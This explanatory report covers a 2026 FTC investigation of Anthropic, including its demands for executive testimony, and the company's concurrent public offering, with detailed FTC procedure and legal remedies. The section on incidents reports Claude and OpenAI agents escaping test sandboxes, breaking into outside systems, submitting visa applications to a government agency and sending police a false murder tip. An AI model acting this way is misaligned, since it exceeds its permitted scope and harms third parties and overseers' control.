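# The FTC's demand for testimony from Anthropic executives and the company's 2026 public offering

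## The investigation and the share offering in outline

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, published the document US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The same day the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, demanded that Anthropic executives testify in an investigation of possible harm to consumers. The investigation was still open when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

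### The two agencies and the company

The FTC enforces federal consumer-protection law and shares the enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. In consumer protection it relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, says the ban covers, for example, how a company charges for its services and claims that mislead its users. An FTC investigation comes before any lawsuit and may end without one, so opening an investigation does not mean the agency has found that the company broke the law. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in 2026 to deal with advanced AI.

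The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale and trading of shares and bonds. In a share offering, SEC staff read the company's documents, ask for corrections and additions, and decide when the sale may go ahead, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged the accuracy of the prospectus, and that telling buyers otherwise is a criminal offence. The SEC works separately from the FTC, which has no vote on whether an offering proceeds, and the SEC does not rule on whether a company deceived its customers.

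Former leaders of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that the company was unprofitable under standard accounting rules and owed $6.2 billion. It had signed leases and other deals that required it to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months.

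Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Buyers of the public shares get little control over that balance. According to the S-1, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A separate entity that belongs to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on the matters that go before stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors who disliked how management was handling a regulator could not realistically vote the managers out. They would have to rely on the company's disclosures and on paying a price that allowed for the risk.

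### How a company goes public

In an initial public offering, or IPO, a company sells shares to the public for the first time and lists them on an exchange, where anyone can trade them. The company raises money without borrowing, and employees and early investors can eventually sell their shares on the exchange. Banks called underwriters buy the shares at a discount and resell them to investors. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led the underwriters for Anthropic's IPO.

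A company planning to go public usually starts by sending the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, the Form S-1. This contains the prospectus, which describes the business, its accounts and the risk factors, meaning things that could make the investment lose value. SEC staff comment on the draft and the company revises it, and outsiders see none of this unless the company decides to go ahead. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted such a draft, which gave it "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review". The offering would depend on market conditions and other factors. Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) reported the submission the same day, when the number of shares and the price had not been set.

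Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly nearly five months later. In its notice of 26 October, Anthropic (2026) gave the exchange, Nasdaq, and the trading symbol, ANT, but still no share count or price range, and the cover of the S-1 has blanks for both. Anyone could now read the company's accounts and risk factors, but nobody could buy shares yet, because a company may not sell shares or accept offers for them until its registration statement becomes effective.

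Under the Securities Act of 1933, a registration statement ordinarily takes effect on the twentieth day after filing. Anthropic, like most companies in its position, included a paragraph on the cover that delays this until the SEC declares the statement effective. The delay gives SEC staff time to comment and lets the company and its banks choose a day that suits them.

Between the public filing and the sale, a company updates the S-1 by amendment. Anthropic filed three amendments:

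- Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), of 2 November, still had no price on its cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it added third-quarter results: revenue rose to $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company swung back to an operating loss.
- Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 10 November, the day the company announced its price range.
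- Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), of 17 November, records that Nasdaq had approved the listing.

Amendments to the filing are as important for legal news as for financial results. If a company receives a government demand after its first public filing, it can describe the demand in the next amendment, before it sells any shares in the offering.

The roadshow is the period in which a company and its banks present the offering to investors and collect orders. Anthropic opened its roadshow on 10 November, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company was selling about 801 million of these, and existing stockholders were selling the other 24 million or so and would keep the proceeds from those. A price range at this stage is an estimate, and the orders show whether investors will pay it. Amendment No. 3, a week into the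 roadshow, changed neither the range nor the number of shares.

On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83, five dollars above the top of the range, for 980 million shares, 155 million more than it had proposed. Only investors who received shares in the offering itself paid $83. When trading began on the exchange the next day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report.

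The sale closed on 20 November, when investors paid and received their shares. By then the underwriters had used in full their option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion before fees and expenses (Anthropic, 2026). The $81 billion figure in some reports covers only the first 980 million shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price in a private placement, which was not registered with the SEC.

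### How the investigation unfolded

The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, but it had begun earlier. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* places the start in the summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, put it "earlier this year", and the New York Post, which broke the story, wrote that the investigation had been under way for months. None of these accounts is precise enough to show whether the FTC was already investigating on 1 June, when Anthropic submitted its confidential draft.

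The investigation followed disclosures by both Anthropic and OpenAI of cases in which their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a testing environment and attacked outside computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A senior FTC official told Reuters that Ferguson had concerns about the companies before that attack and that the attack made the matter more urgent (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). A week earlier, Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test end up hacking someone.

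On 30 September, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the investigation existed but declined to say more, according to AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). An official whom Reuters did not name gave more detail, describing an industry-wide investigation and saying the FTC planned to issue formal demands for information and to compel testimony from executives at top AI developers. The official also named METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The plan to question executives was therefore public 26 days before Anthropic's S-1 was. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment.

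The FTC sent the first demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on Wednesday 14 October. They were civil investigative demands, which news reports usually call subpoenas. The FTC can use them to compel documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit, and can ask a court to enforce them if a recipient refuses. Curi, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The requests for marketing materials and privacy policies fit a consumer-protection case, in which what a company told its customers can matter as much as what its product did. An FTC spokesperson then confirmed the demands on the record to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*), but not the details of their contents.

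The FTC then sent demands for testimony to Anthropic executives on Monday 26 October, an agency spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name anyone. Anthropic's notice of its S-1 was online by about 9 a.m. Washington time, and Curi's report appeared at 2 p.m. The report does not give the time the FTC sent the demands, so it cannot show whether they came before or after the notice. It describes 26 October as the day Anthropic pitched its shares to investors, which is only loosely true because the roadshow was still two weeks away. Anthropic addressed the investigation that day in the S-1, warning investors that it could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

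### Both tracks by date

| Date (2026) | FTC investigation | Anthropic's offering | Source of the date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | | Company submits confidential draft S-1 | Anthropic |
| 30 September | FTC confirms the investigation | | AP; Reuters |
| 14 October | FTC sends document demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | | Curi |
| 26 October | FTC sends testimony demands to Anthropic executives | Company files public S-1 | Curi; Anthropic |
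| 2 November | | Amendment No. 1 adds third-quarter results | Anthropic; Nolan |
| 10 November | | Amendment No. 2; price range of $70 to $78; roadshow opens | Anthropic; Anthropic |
| 17 November | | Amendment No. 3; range unchanged | Anthropic |
| 18 November | | SEC declares the registration effective; company sets price at $83 | Anthropic |
| 19 November | | Shares sold at $83 begin trading on Nasdaq | ABC News; Anthropic |
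| 20 November | | Sale closes | Anthropic |

The dates in the offering column all come from company filings and announcements, while those in the FTC column come from what officials and unnamed sources told reporters. The empty FTC cells after 26 October do not necessarily mean that the agency was inactive, because its staff normally do this work in private.

The investigation and the offering raise three questions. The first is what Anthropic had to tell investors about the investigation. That depends partly on whether the investigation was material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would probably weigh it in deciding whether to buy. The second is whether the investigation moved the listing date earlier or later. The shared date of 26 October is only weak evidence that it did. The third is whether investors paid a different price than they would have if the FTC had no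 inquiry open.

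## How the FTC compels executives to testify

The FTC's October demands to Anthropic carried legal deadlines, some of which fell while the company was preparing and selling its shares. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1* gives the FTC the power to issue such demands, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023) sets out the agency's procedure. Under those rules, the civil investigative demand is the only compulsory tool the FTC may use to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC issues subpoenas in the strict sense only in other investigations, such as competition cases.

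### Authorising and issuing a demand

The FTC's commissioners must first pass a resolution authorising compulsory process, meaning legally binding orders to supply evidence. One commissioner then signs each demand and may not delegate this to staff. A resolution can cover a whole field, and the FTC has one for AI. The commissioners voted three to none to authorise compulsory process for ten years in investigations of products and services that use AI, are claimed to be made with it or are claimed to detect it. The law firm Proskauer's *New FTC Resolution Confirms Commission’s Intent to Regulate AI* dates the vote to 21 November 2023, so the resolution runs until late 2033.

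With that resolution in force, staff investigating an AI company need only one commissioner's signature on a demand, not a new vote of the commission. News reports do not say which resolution the October demands cite or who signed them.

Under the U.S. Code, the FTC may send a demand to anyone it has reason to believe may hold information relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC does not have to suspect the recipient of anything, so it can question a customer, a contractor or an outside tester as easily as the company under investigation. METR, which an FTC official named to Reuters in September, is one such tester.

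Each demand must state what conduct the FTC is investigating and which law the conduct may have broken, so Anthropic probably knows more than the public about what the FTC suspects. How much more it knows depends on how specific the demand is. The FTC's rules let it notify a company of an investigation's purpose with just a copy of the commissioners' resolution, and the AI resolution is broad enough to cover almost anything an AI company sells.

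A demand for documents must describe each category of material clearly enough for the recipient to identify it, and must allow a reasonable time to collect it. Someone at the company who knows the facts then swears that the company has handed over everything the demand covers. A demand for testimony gives the date, time and place, and names the official who will ask the questions. The FTC can combine documents, written answers and testimony in one demand, but it asked Anthropic for documents first and twelve days later asked for testimony. That order lets staff question executives about the company's records, if they have time to read them before the hearings.

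### Negotiating and contesting a demand

A recipient must meet FTC staff, in person or by telephone, within 14 days of receiving a demand. It must bring people who know how it keeps its records, and the two sides try to settle any disputes about what it will hand over. Senior staff can change the terms of a demand in writing and can give more time to a recipient that has made satisfactory progress. A demand may be much narrower by the time the company answers it, but outsiders would not see the change because the process is private.

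A recipient that still objects can petition the commissioners to limit or quash (cancel) the demand. The FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2012) made the meeting with staff a condition of petitioning. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the commissioners will consider only objections that the recipient raised at that meeting.

A recipient has 20 days after the FTC serves the demand to file a petition, or until the compliance date if that comes sooner, though staff can extend the deadline. The Code of Federal Regulations limits the petition to 5,000 words. FTC staff may send the commissioners a reply without showing it to the petitioner. A pending petition pauses the deadline for the disputed parts of the demand, but the recipient must still comply with the rest. The commissioners rule within 40 days.

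The procedure favours the FTC because the body that authorised the demand also rules on objections to it. The petition and the ruling both go on the public record, apart from any passages the FTC agrees to keep confidential. A company about to sell shares therefore has an extra reason to settle its differences with FTC staff, since investors could learn more about the investigation from its petition.

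### Testimony from a company and from a named person

The FTC can address a demand for testimony to a company or to an individual, and the choice determines who answers the questions.

A demand to a company lists the subjects the FTC wants to cover, and the company picks the witness. It may send an officer, director, managing agent or anyone else who agrees to speak for it, and it may divide the subjects among several people. The answers bind the company and must cover everything it knows or could reasonably find out about those subjects, so witnesses have to prepare to testify even about matters they had no part in.

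When the FTC names a person in a demand for testimony, that person must appear and cannot send a colleague. If the demand names only the company, the company chooses who testifies. Suppose staff want to know when an executive learned of a security incident and what marketing the executive then approved. The company might send its head of security, who could report what the company knew but not what the executive was thinking. Staff can be sure of questioning the executive directly only if they name the executive in the demand.

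News reports do not make clear whether the FTC's demands named particular Anthropic executives or required the company to choose someone to testify for it. Curi reported that the FTC had sent demands "for Anthropic executives to testify" and that "individuals" at other AI companies had received them too. This wording suggests demands to named people, but it is a reporter's summary of what a spokesperson said, and a company might well choose an executive to speak for it. The FTC can also serve a demand on a company by delivering it to an executive officer, who is not necessarily the person who has to testify.

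### The investigational hearing

The witness testifies under oath at an investigational hearing, which is closed to the public. FTC staff ask the questions, and a stenographer records the testimony. No judge is present. The hearing takes place in a federal court district where the witness lives, is found or does business, unless the two sides agree on another location. The FTC therefore cannot automatically summon a San Francisco executive to Washington.

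Witnesses may bring a lawyer, who can advise them in confidence about any question, whether or not they ask for advice. Under the U.S. Code, a witness may refuse to answer only on the ground of a constitutional or other legal right or privilege, such as the confidentiality of legal advice. A witness cannot refuse because a question is irrelevant, repetitive or embarrassing. The lawyer must state any objection briefly and without argument. The questioning then moves on, though the official in charge may adjourn the hearing after an objection and recall the witness later. After the questioning, the witness can ask to clarify earlier answers, and the official would ordinarily agree.

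A witness may also refuse to answer on the ground of self-incrimination. The FTC can then ask the Attorney General to approve an order that compels the answer in exchange for immunity, which generally prevents prosecutors from using the testimony against the witness. Although a consumer-protection investigation is civil, witnesses may still worry about prosecution because the FTC can pass transcripts to criminal investigators.

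Witnesses can read the transcript afterwards and change their answers, in substance as well as wording, if they give reasons. The FTC keeps the changes and the reasons with the original. If a witness has not signed the transcript within 30 days, the hearing official signs it and notes why.

The restrictions on attendance could matter to a company writing a prospectus. When the FTC questions someone under a civil investigative demand, the official must exclude everyone except the witness, the witness's lawyer, FTC staff and the person recording the testimony. Others may stay only if both the official and the witness agree. Only the witness is entitled to a copy of the transcript, and the FTC may for good cause limit the witness to reading it. If an executive hired a separate lawyer, Anthropic might have no representative in the room and have to rely on the executive to learn what the FTC had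 asked.

### What happens if a recipient refuses

If a witness refuses to testify, the FTC must ask a federal district court to order compliance, because it cannot fine or jail the witness itself. The recipient of the demand can argue in court that it is unlawful or too broad. Some recipients sue first, for example by claiming that the demand is retaliation. Either side can appeal the court's final order, and anyone who disobeys the order risks punishment for contempt.

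These steps take time, and a company might hope to gain from the delay. Ferguson warned against this in an interview with the legal news service MLex four months before the October demands. He said he was ready to sue any company against which the FTC already had enough evidence: "I don't care if you haven't responded to the CID [civil investigative demand]" (Vasant, 2026, *US FTC's Ferguson warns of consequences if companies ignore subpoenas*). If the evidence fell short, he would ask a court to enforce the demand instead, because a federal complaint is "a grave matter". He also objected to companies that hand over material a little at a time to make enforcement harder.

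Ferguson cited Amazon as an example of a company that withheld evidence. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over how Amazon signed customers up for its Prime subscription, the FTC asked a federal judge to punish the company for wrongly claiming legal privilege over documents. The judge gave the FTC 90 days to gather evidence about those documents and barred Amazon from using them in its favour. As in this case, the FTC can keep collecting evidence after it sues, under a judge's supervision.

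Ferguson also said that the FTC was more likely to negotiate a settlement with companies that answered its demands fully and honestly. He was speaking about companies in general, and the interview appeared three months before the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies. His remarks suggest that Anthropic could not count on postponing a lawsuit by answering slowly, but they do not show that the FTC has a case ready against Anthropic or that the company has held anything back.

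### Who may see the evidence

An FTC official called a custodian keeps the documents, written answers and transcripts. With several exceptions, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–2* bars anyone outside the FTC from examining them without the consent of whoever supplied them. The public cannot obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone who asks access to many federal records.

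The exceptions are wide:

- **Congress.** Either chamber or any of its committees can obtain the material. If the supplier marked it confidential, the FTC must tell the supplier about the request.
- **Other law enforcement agencies.** Federal and state agencies can receive copies if they certify that they will keep them confidential and use them only for law enforcement. Foreign agencies can receive them under stricter conditions.
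- **Legal proceedings.** If the FTC brings a case, its lawyers can use the material as evidence, and some of it may then become public.

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws on the day the FTC sent its document demands. The FTC could realistically share evidence it gets from a company with the states, and that evidence could in principle help a state build a similar case. The statute has no separate exception for the Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs.

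The company can ask for its material back if the investigation ends without a case or the FTC doesn't bring one within a reasonable time, though the FTC may keep its own copies.

These confidentiality rules restrict what the FTC may do with the evidence but do not prevent a company from telling its investors about a demand. They protect the evidence more strictly than the existence of an investigation. FTC investigations are generally nonpublic, but the agency confirmed this one and both rounds of demands.

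### How a demand differs from a Section 6(b) study

The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a study, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In September 2025, it sent such orders to companies that offer AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or role-play. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer in writing. The questions covered how the companies made money from users' attention, how they tested for harm before and after release, and how they enforced age limits. The FTC also asked for each product's 100 most popular characters, ranked separately by number of users and by how often and how long people chatted with them.

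Recipients must answer a Section 6(b) order too, and a company official must swear to the answers. But the FTC uses these orders to learn about an industry, and in the companion order it promised to report confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form. The FTC does not have to describe a suspected violation in these orders, and its rules do not allow it to use them to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

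The FTC may issue a civil investigative demand only to look for possible violations of the law. The October demands therefore show that the AI investigation is not a study of this kind, even though the official who spoke to Reuters called it "industry-wide". The recipients had to prepare for the chance that the FTC would later use their answers in a case against them.

### What is known about the October demands

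The FTC has not published the October demands. The table traces each reported fact to the person who supplied it.

| Reported fact | Source |
| --- | --- |
| The FTC sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI | FTC spokesperson, to CBS News |
| Each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies | One unnamed person, to Curi |
| The FTC planned to make executives testify about their products | The same unnamed person, to Curi; an unnamed senior FTC official had told Reuters of a plan to question executives |
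| The FTC sent demands for Anthropic executives to testify | FTC spokesperson, to Curi |
| People at other AI companies received testimony demands | The same spokesperson, without names or numbers |

Several outlets have repeated the page count and the list of documents. These details are plausible, and the FTC has not publicly disputed them in any of these reports, but they all come from one anonymous person who spoke to Curi. Stanciuc credits Curi's source, and Curi's second article repeats the details as fact without citing a new source.

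The FTC may have demanded testimony from people at more companies than the two that had to supply documents. Only Anthropic and OpenAI received document demands earlier in October, but the spokesperson referred to people at other "companies", in the plural. If Curi reported that word exactly, at least one more company was involved.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc found no statement from Anthropic in the reports published by 17 October. Securities law limits what a company may say in public around a share offering, so Anthropic's silence is not a sign of resistance.

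### The position in early December

Curi's report of 26 October appears to be the latest detailed news about the demands. As of early December 2026, there were no prominent reports that an Anthropic executive had testified, that anyone had petitioned against a demand, or that the FTC had narrowed a demand or filed a complaint against the company.

The FTC's standard deadlines give a rough timeline, assuming the agency served the demands on the days it sent them. Anthropic would have had to meet staff about the documents by 28 October and about the testimony by 9 November. Unless staff allowed more time, any petition would have been due by 3 November for the documents and by about 15 November for the testimony. Both deadlines fell before Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. If Anthropic had petitioned on the last day, the commissioners would have had until 13 December to rule on the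 documents and until about 25 December to rule on the testimony.

The lack of news is some evidence that nobody petitioned and stronger evidence that the FTC had not sued, because petitions go on the public record and a lawsuit against Anthropic would have been major news. It is little evidence of whether anyone had testified or the FTC had narrowed its demand, because both happen in private. An Anthropic executive could have testified before the shares were listed, or still have been waiting in December for a hearing date.

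## What the FTC could find and what it could order

If the FTC brings a consumer-protection case against Anthropic, it will have to prove that the company did something deceptive or unfair. These are separate violations of Section 5, each with its own test.

### The tests for deception and unfairness

In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (2016) restated the test for deception that it has used since 1983. What a company says, leaves out or does is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer in that situation and is also material. "Material" here means likely to affect what a consumer does or buys, whereas in securities law it refers to investors. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also does not have to prove that consumers were actually injured, according to a legal outline from ANA, the US advertisers' trade association.

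A company can also deceive consumers by leaving information out. Under its 1983 statement, the FTC can sometimes presume that an omission will give consumers a false belief, but in other cases it may need evidence of what they expected. It also presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

A practice can be unfair even if the company told no lies. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a copy of an FTC guide for small businesses, gives three conditions. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers must have had no reasonable way to avoid the injury, and the benefits must not outweigh it. A serious risk of harm can meet the first condition if it is not speculative.

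### The incidents and Anthropic's response

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three cases, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of an outside organisation. The company blamed a configuration mistake that had left the test machines online. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of the organisation's live data.

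Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January, found in test records that its first search had missed, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. The model in that case read personal information, according to OffSeq's 2026 summary of the story, which has the same title.

The incidents involving government systems became public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described, among other things, models submitting sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies, which the company did not name. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August.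 The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems.

On 18 July a Claude model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

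Anthropic says it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day its search found the first signs of trouble, and four days later notified the affected organisations it could reach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, says the company also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It built a monitor that stops a suspicious test and alerts a person, and it asked outside testers to follow stricter practices. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that by 9 October, when Anthropic disclosed the incidents involving government systems, it had also switched off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

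### Security incidents and safeguards

Unfairness is the more natural charge for the first two subjects of the FTC's demands, security incidents and safeguards. The FTC could argue that Anthropic ran risky tests without adequate controls, endangering people who could not protect themselves because they did not know about the tests.

Some of the evidence for poor controls comes from Anthropic itself. In its August post, the company attributed the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security" and wrote that it had relied largely on one layer of defence where it needed several. A follow-up letter published by Congressman Casar's office asked whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for checking the logs. The FTC can compel Anthropic to answer this question, which, according to the letter, the company did not answer when Congress first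 asked it in August.

The FTC would find it harder to prove substantial injury. Most of the known victims were organisations. Individuals whose data a model read could count as injured consumers even if they had never used Claude, because the injury does not have to fall on a company's own customers. But no published account identifies anyone who lost money or whose data was misused. Anthropic wrote that the incidents it disclosed in October had "minimal real-world impact", but that assessment does not cover the more serious cases from July and September. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told the company to help "any harmed Americans" but did not identify any.

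OpenAI's position is worse on this point. It disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites at least 53 times, which directly violated consumers' privacy (Deutscher, 2026, *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*). Anthropic has reported nothing comparable.

Anthropic could reply that testing benefits the public by finding dangerous abilities before a model is released. The FTC would probably accept that and object only to the missing controls. It could point out that Anthropic put many of them in place within about a month, which suggests they were affordable all along.

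Criminal misuse of released models has a clearer link to consumer injury. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminal operations that used Claude, including a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people. Anthropic says it disrupted these operations. The FTC has also moved away from holding the maker of an AI tool responsible for what its users might do. In 2024 it imposed a consent order on Rytr, whose writing assistant could produce fake product reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, and in December 2025 the FTC under his leadership cancelled the order.

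### Marketing and privacy policies

Deception fits the other two subjects better, because the FTC can compare what the company told consumers with what it did. The agency would need a specific statement, because a general claim to develop AI responsibly is probably too vague to prove false.

Anthropic makes more precise statements on its voluntary commitments page. For example, it says it has worked with independent organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, to test its models. The FTC would find that statement hard to challenge, since outside testing did take place. It could much more easily challenge a promise that the company kept its tests sealed off from the internet or watched them continuously. News reports have not identified such a promise, and the FTC may have asked for marketing materials partly to look for one.

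The FTC could also consider Anthropic's public statements after the incidents. On 30 July Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it had found. A customer could reasonably rely on that assurance, and the FTC can check it against internal test results. The statement concerned attacks on computer systems, so the false police tip from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model already on sale, does not disprove it.

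Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that in June the company quietly downgraded certain requests made to its most capable model. After criticism, it said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request for national security reasons. A customer who pays for one level of service and unknowingly gets a lower one has a plausible complaint that the company failed to disclose the downgrade. Anthropic could answer that it had a security reason and changed its policy within days. No published source links this episode to the FTC's investigation.

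The FTC has a relatively simple case when a company breaks a specific promise in its privacy policy. The known facts give little evidence that Anthropic broke such a promise to Claude's users. Anthropic says the July tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to customer data. The documents the FTC has demanded could contradict that or reveal a different privacy problem.

### Whether a testing incident can harm or mislead consumers

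The weak point in the FTC's case is that Section 5 protects consumers, and these incidents happened in testing and internal use. The State Department was not a consumer when it received false visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force called the use of government systems "fraudulent", but misleading an agency is different from misleading customers. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the investigation as the first major US regulatory action since the reports of rogue AI, so there is little precedent.

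The FTC's best answer is that the tests revealed facts about a product that Anthropic sells as safe. People who give Claude access to their files, email and web browsers would want to know that related models had entered strangers' systems, and that one model carried on after recognising that the system was real. If Anthropic's marketing gave customers a more reassuring picture, the FTC could call the marketing deceptive without finding that the tests had injured anyone.

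Anthropic's best defence is that it disclosed the problems itself. It says it had already described both behavioural problems behind the July incidents in system cards, the technical reports it issues with its models. It also ran the search that found the incidents, and the two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. It would be odd to accuse a company of hiding a flaw it had documented publicly. The tests also differed from normal use because Anthropic had deliberately turned off safeguards that customers' models have.

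The FTC could reply that few customers read system cards, and that a disclosure in a technical document does not correct a misleading advertisement. That principle is sound, but it applies only if the FTC can identify a misleading advertisement. On the public evidence, a deception case based on a specific safety claim looks more promising than an unfairness case based on the tests. Neither looks strong yet, though the documents the FTC has demanded could change that.

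### Limits on money

Even if the FTC proved its case, it could not fine Anthropic for a first violation of Section 5 alone. Civil penalties become available in three main situations:

- The company violates an FTC order that already binds it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 arose this way.
- The company knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, or a statute that Congress treats like one.
- The company knowingly does something that the FTC has already condemned in a litigated order against someone else. The FTC usually establishes knowledge by sending a formal notice in advance.

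In January 2025, the FTC set the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The total can grow quickly if a court counts each affected customer or each day as a separate violation.

Refunds are also difficult to obtain. For about forty years the FTC got most of its refunds for fraud victims under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a payday lender challenged an order to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not monetary awards.

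In *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee in April, the FTC accepts that the ruling was correct and asks Congress to change the law. There has been no prominent report since then that Congress has done so.

The FTC still has ways to get money. It can win an administrative order and then sue for refunds under Section 19 of the FTC Act, but it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also bring a case with a state whose own law allows refunds or penalties. The FTC told the Senate about a joint case with Maryland against a group of car dealerships, in which more than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds.

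The FTC can also use a more specific statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the important terms before taking payment details. A company that knowingly violates the law can face penalties for a first violation. In 2021 the FTC used it against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, for failing to tell subscribers that it was obstructing their use of the service. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, so if the FTC wanted a large payment, a claim about what subscribers received would be more useful than one about the tests.

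Recent rule changes have made little difference to this position. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule on subscriptions but left the subscription statute in force. Companies had to comply fully with amended children's privacy rules by April 2026, and in May the FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove certain sexual images within 48 hours. Neither the privacy rules nor the Act addresses the conduct that reportedly prompted this investigation.

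### How the investigation could end

**Closure without action.** The FTC can close an investigation without requiring a payment or imposing conditions, and it does not always announce the closure. Closing an investigation does not clear the company, and the FTC can open another one later.

Most companies that face an FTC consumer-protection complaint settle through a consent order, usually without admitting or denying the allegations. The commissioners vote on the agreement, and the public has 30 days to comment before it becomes final. The order commonly lasts 20 years.

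The closest model for Anthropic may be Zoom's 2020 settlement of FTC allegations that it had overstated the encryption of its video calls. Zoom paid nothing but had to set up a security programme and undergo outside assessments every two years. A company can also agree to pay money that a court might not have awarded. In 2025 accessiBe paid $1 million over claims about an AI tool meant to make websites accessible to disabled people. An order against Anthropic could similarly forbid it to misstate its safeguards, and could require controls on testing, outside audits and prompt reports of incidents. The larger financial risk would come later, because each violation of the order could bring a penalty.

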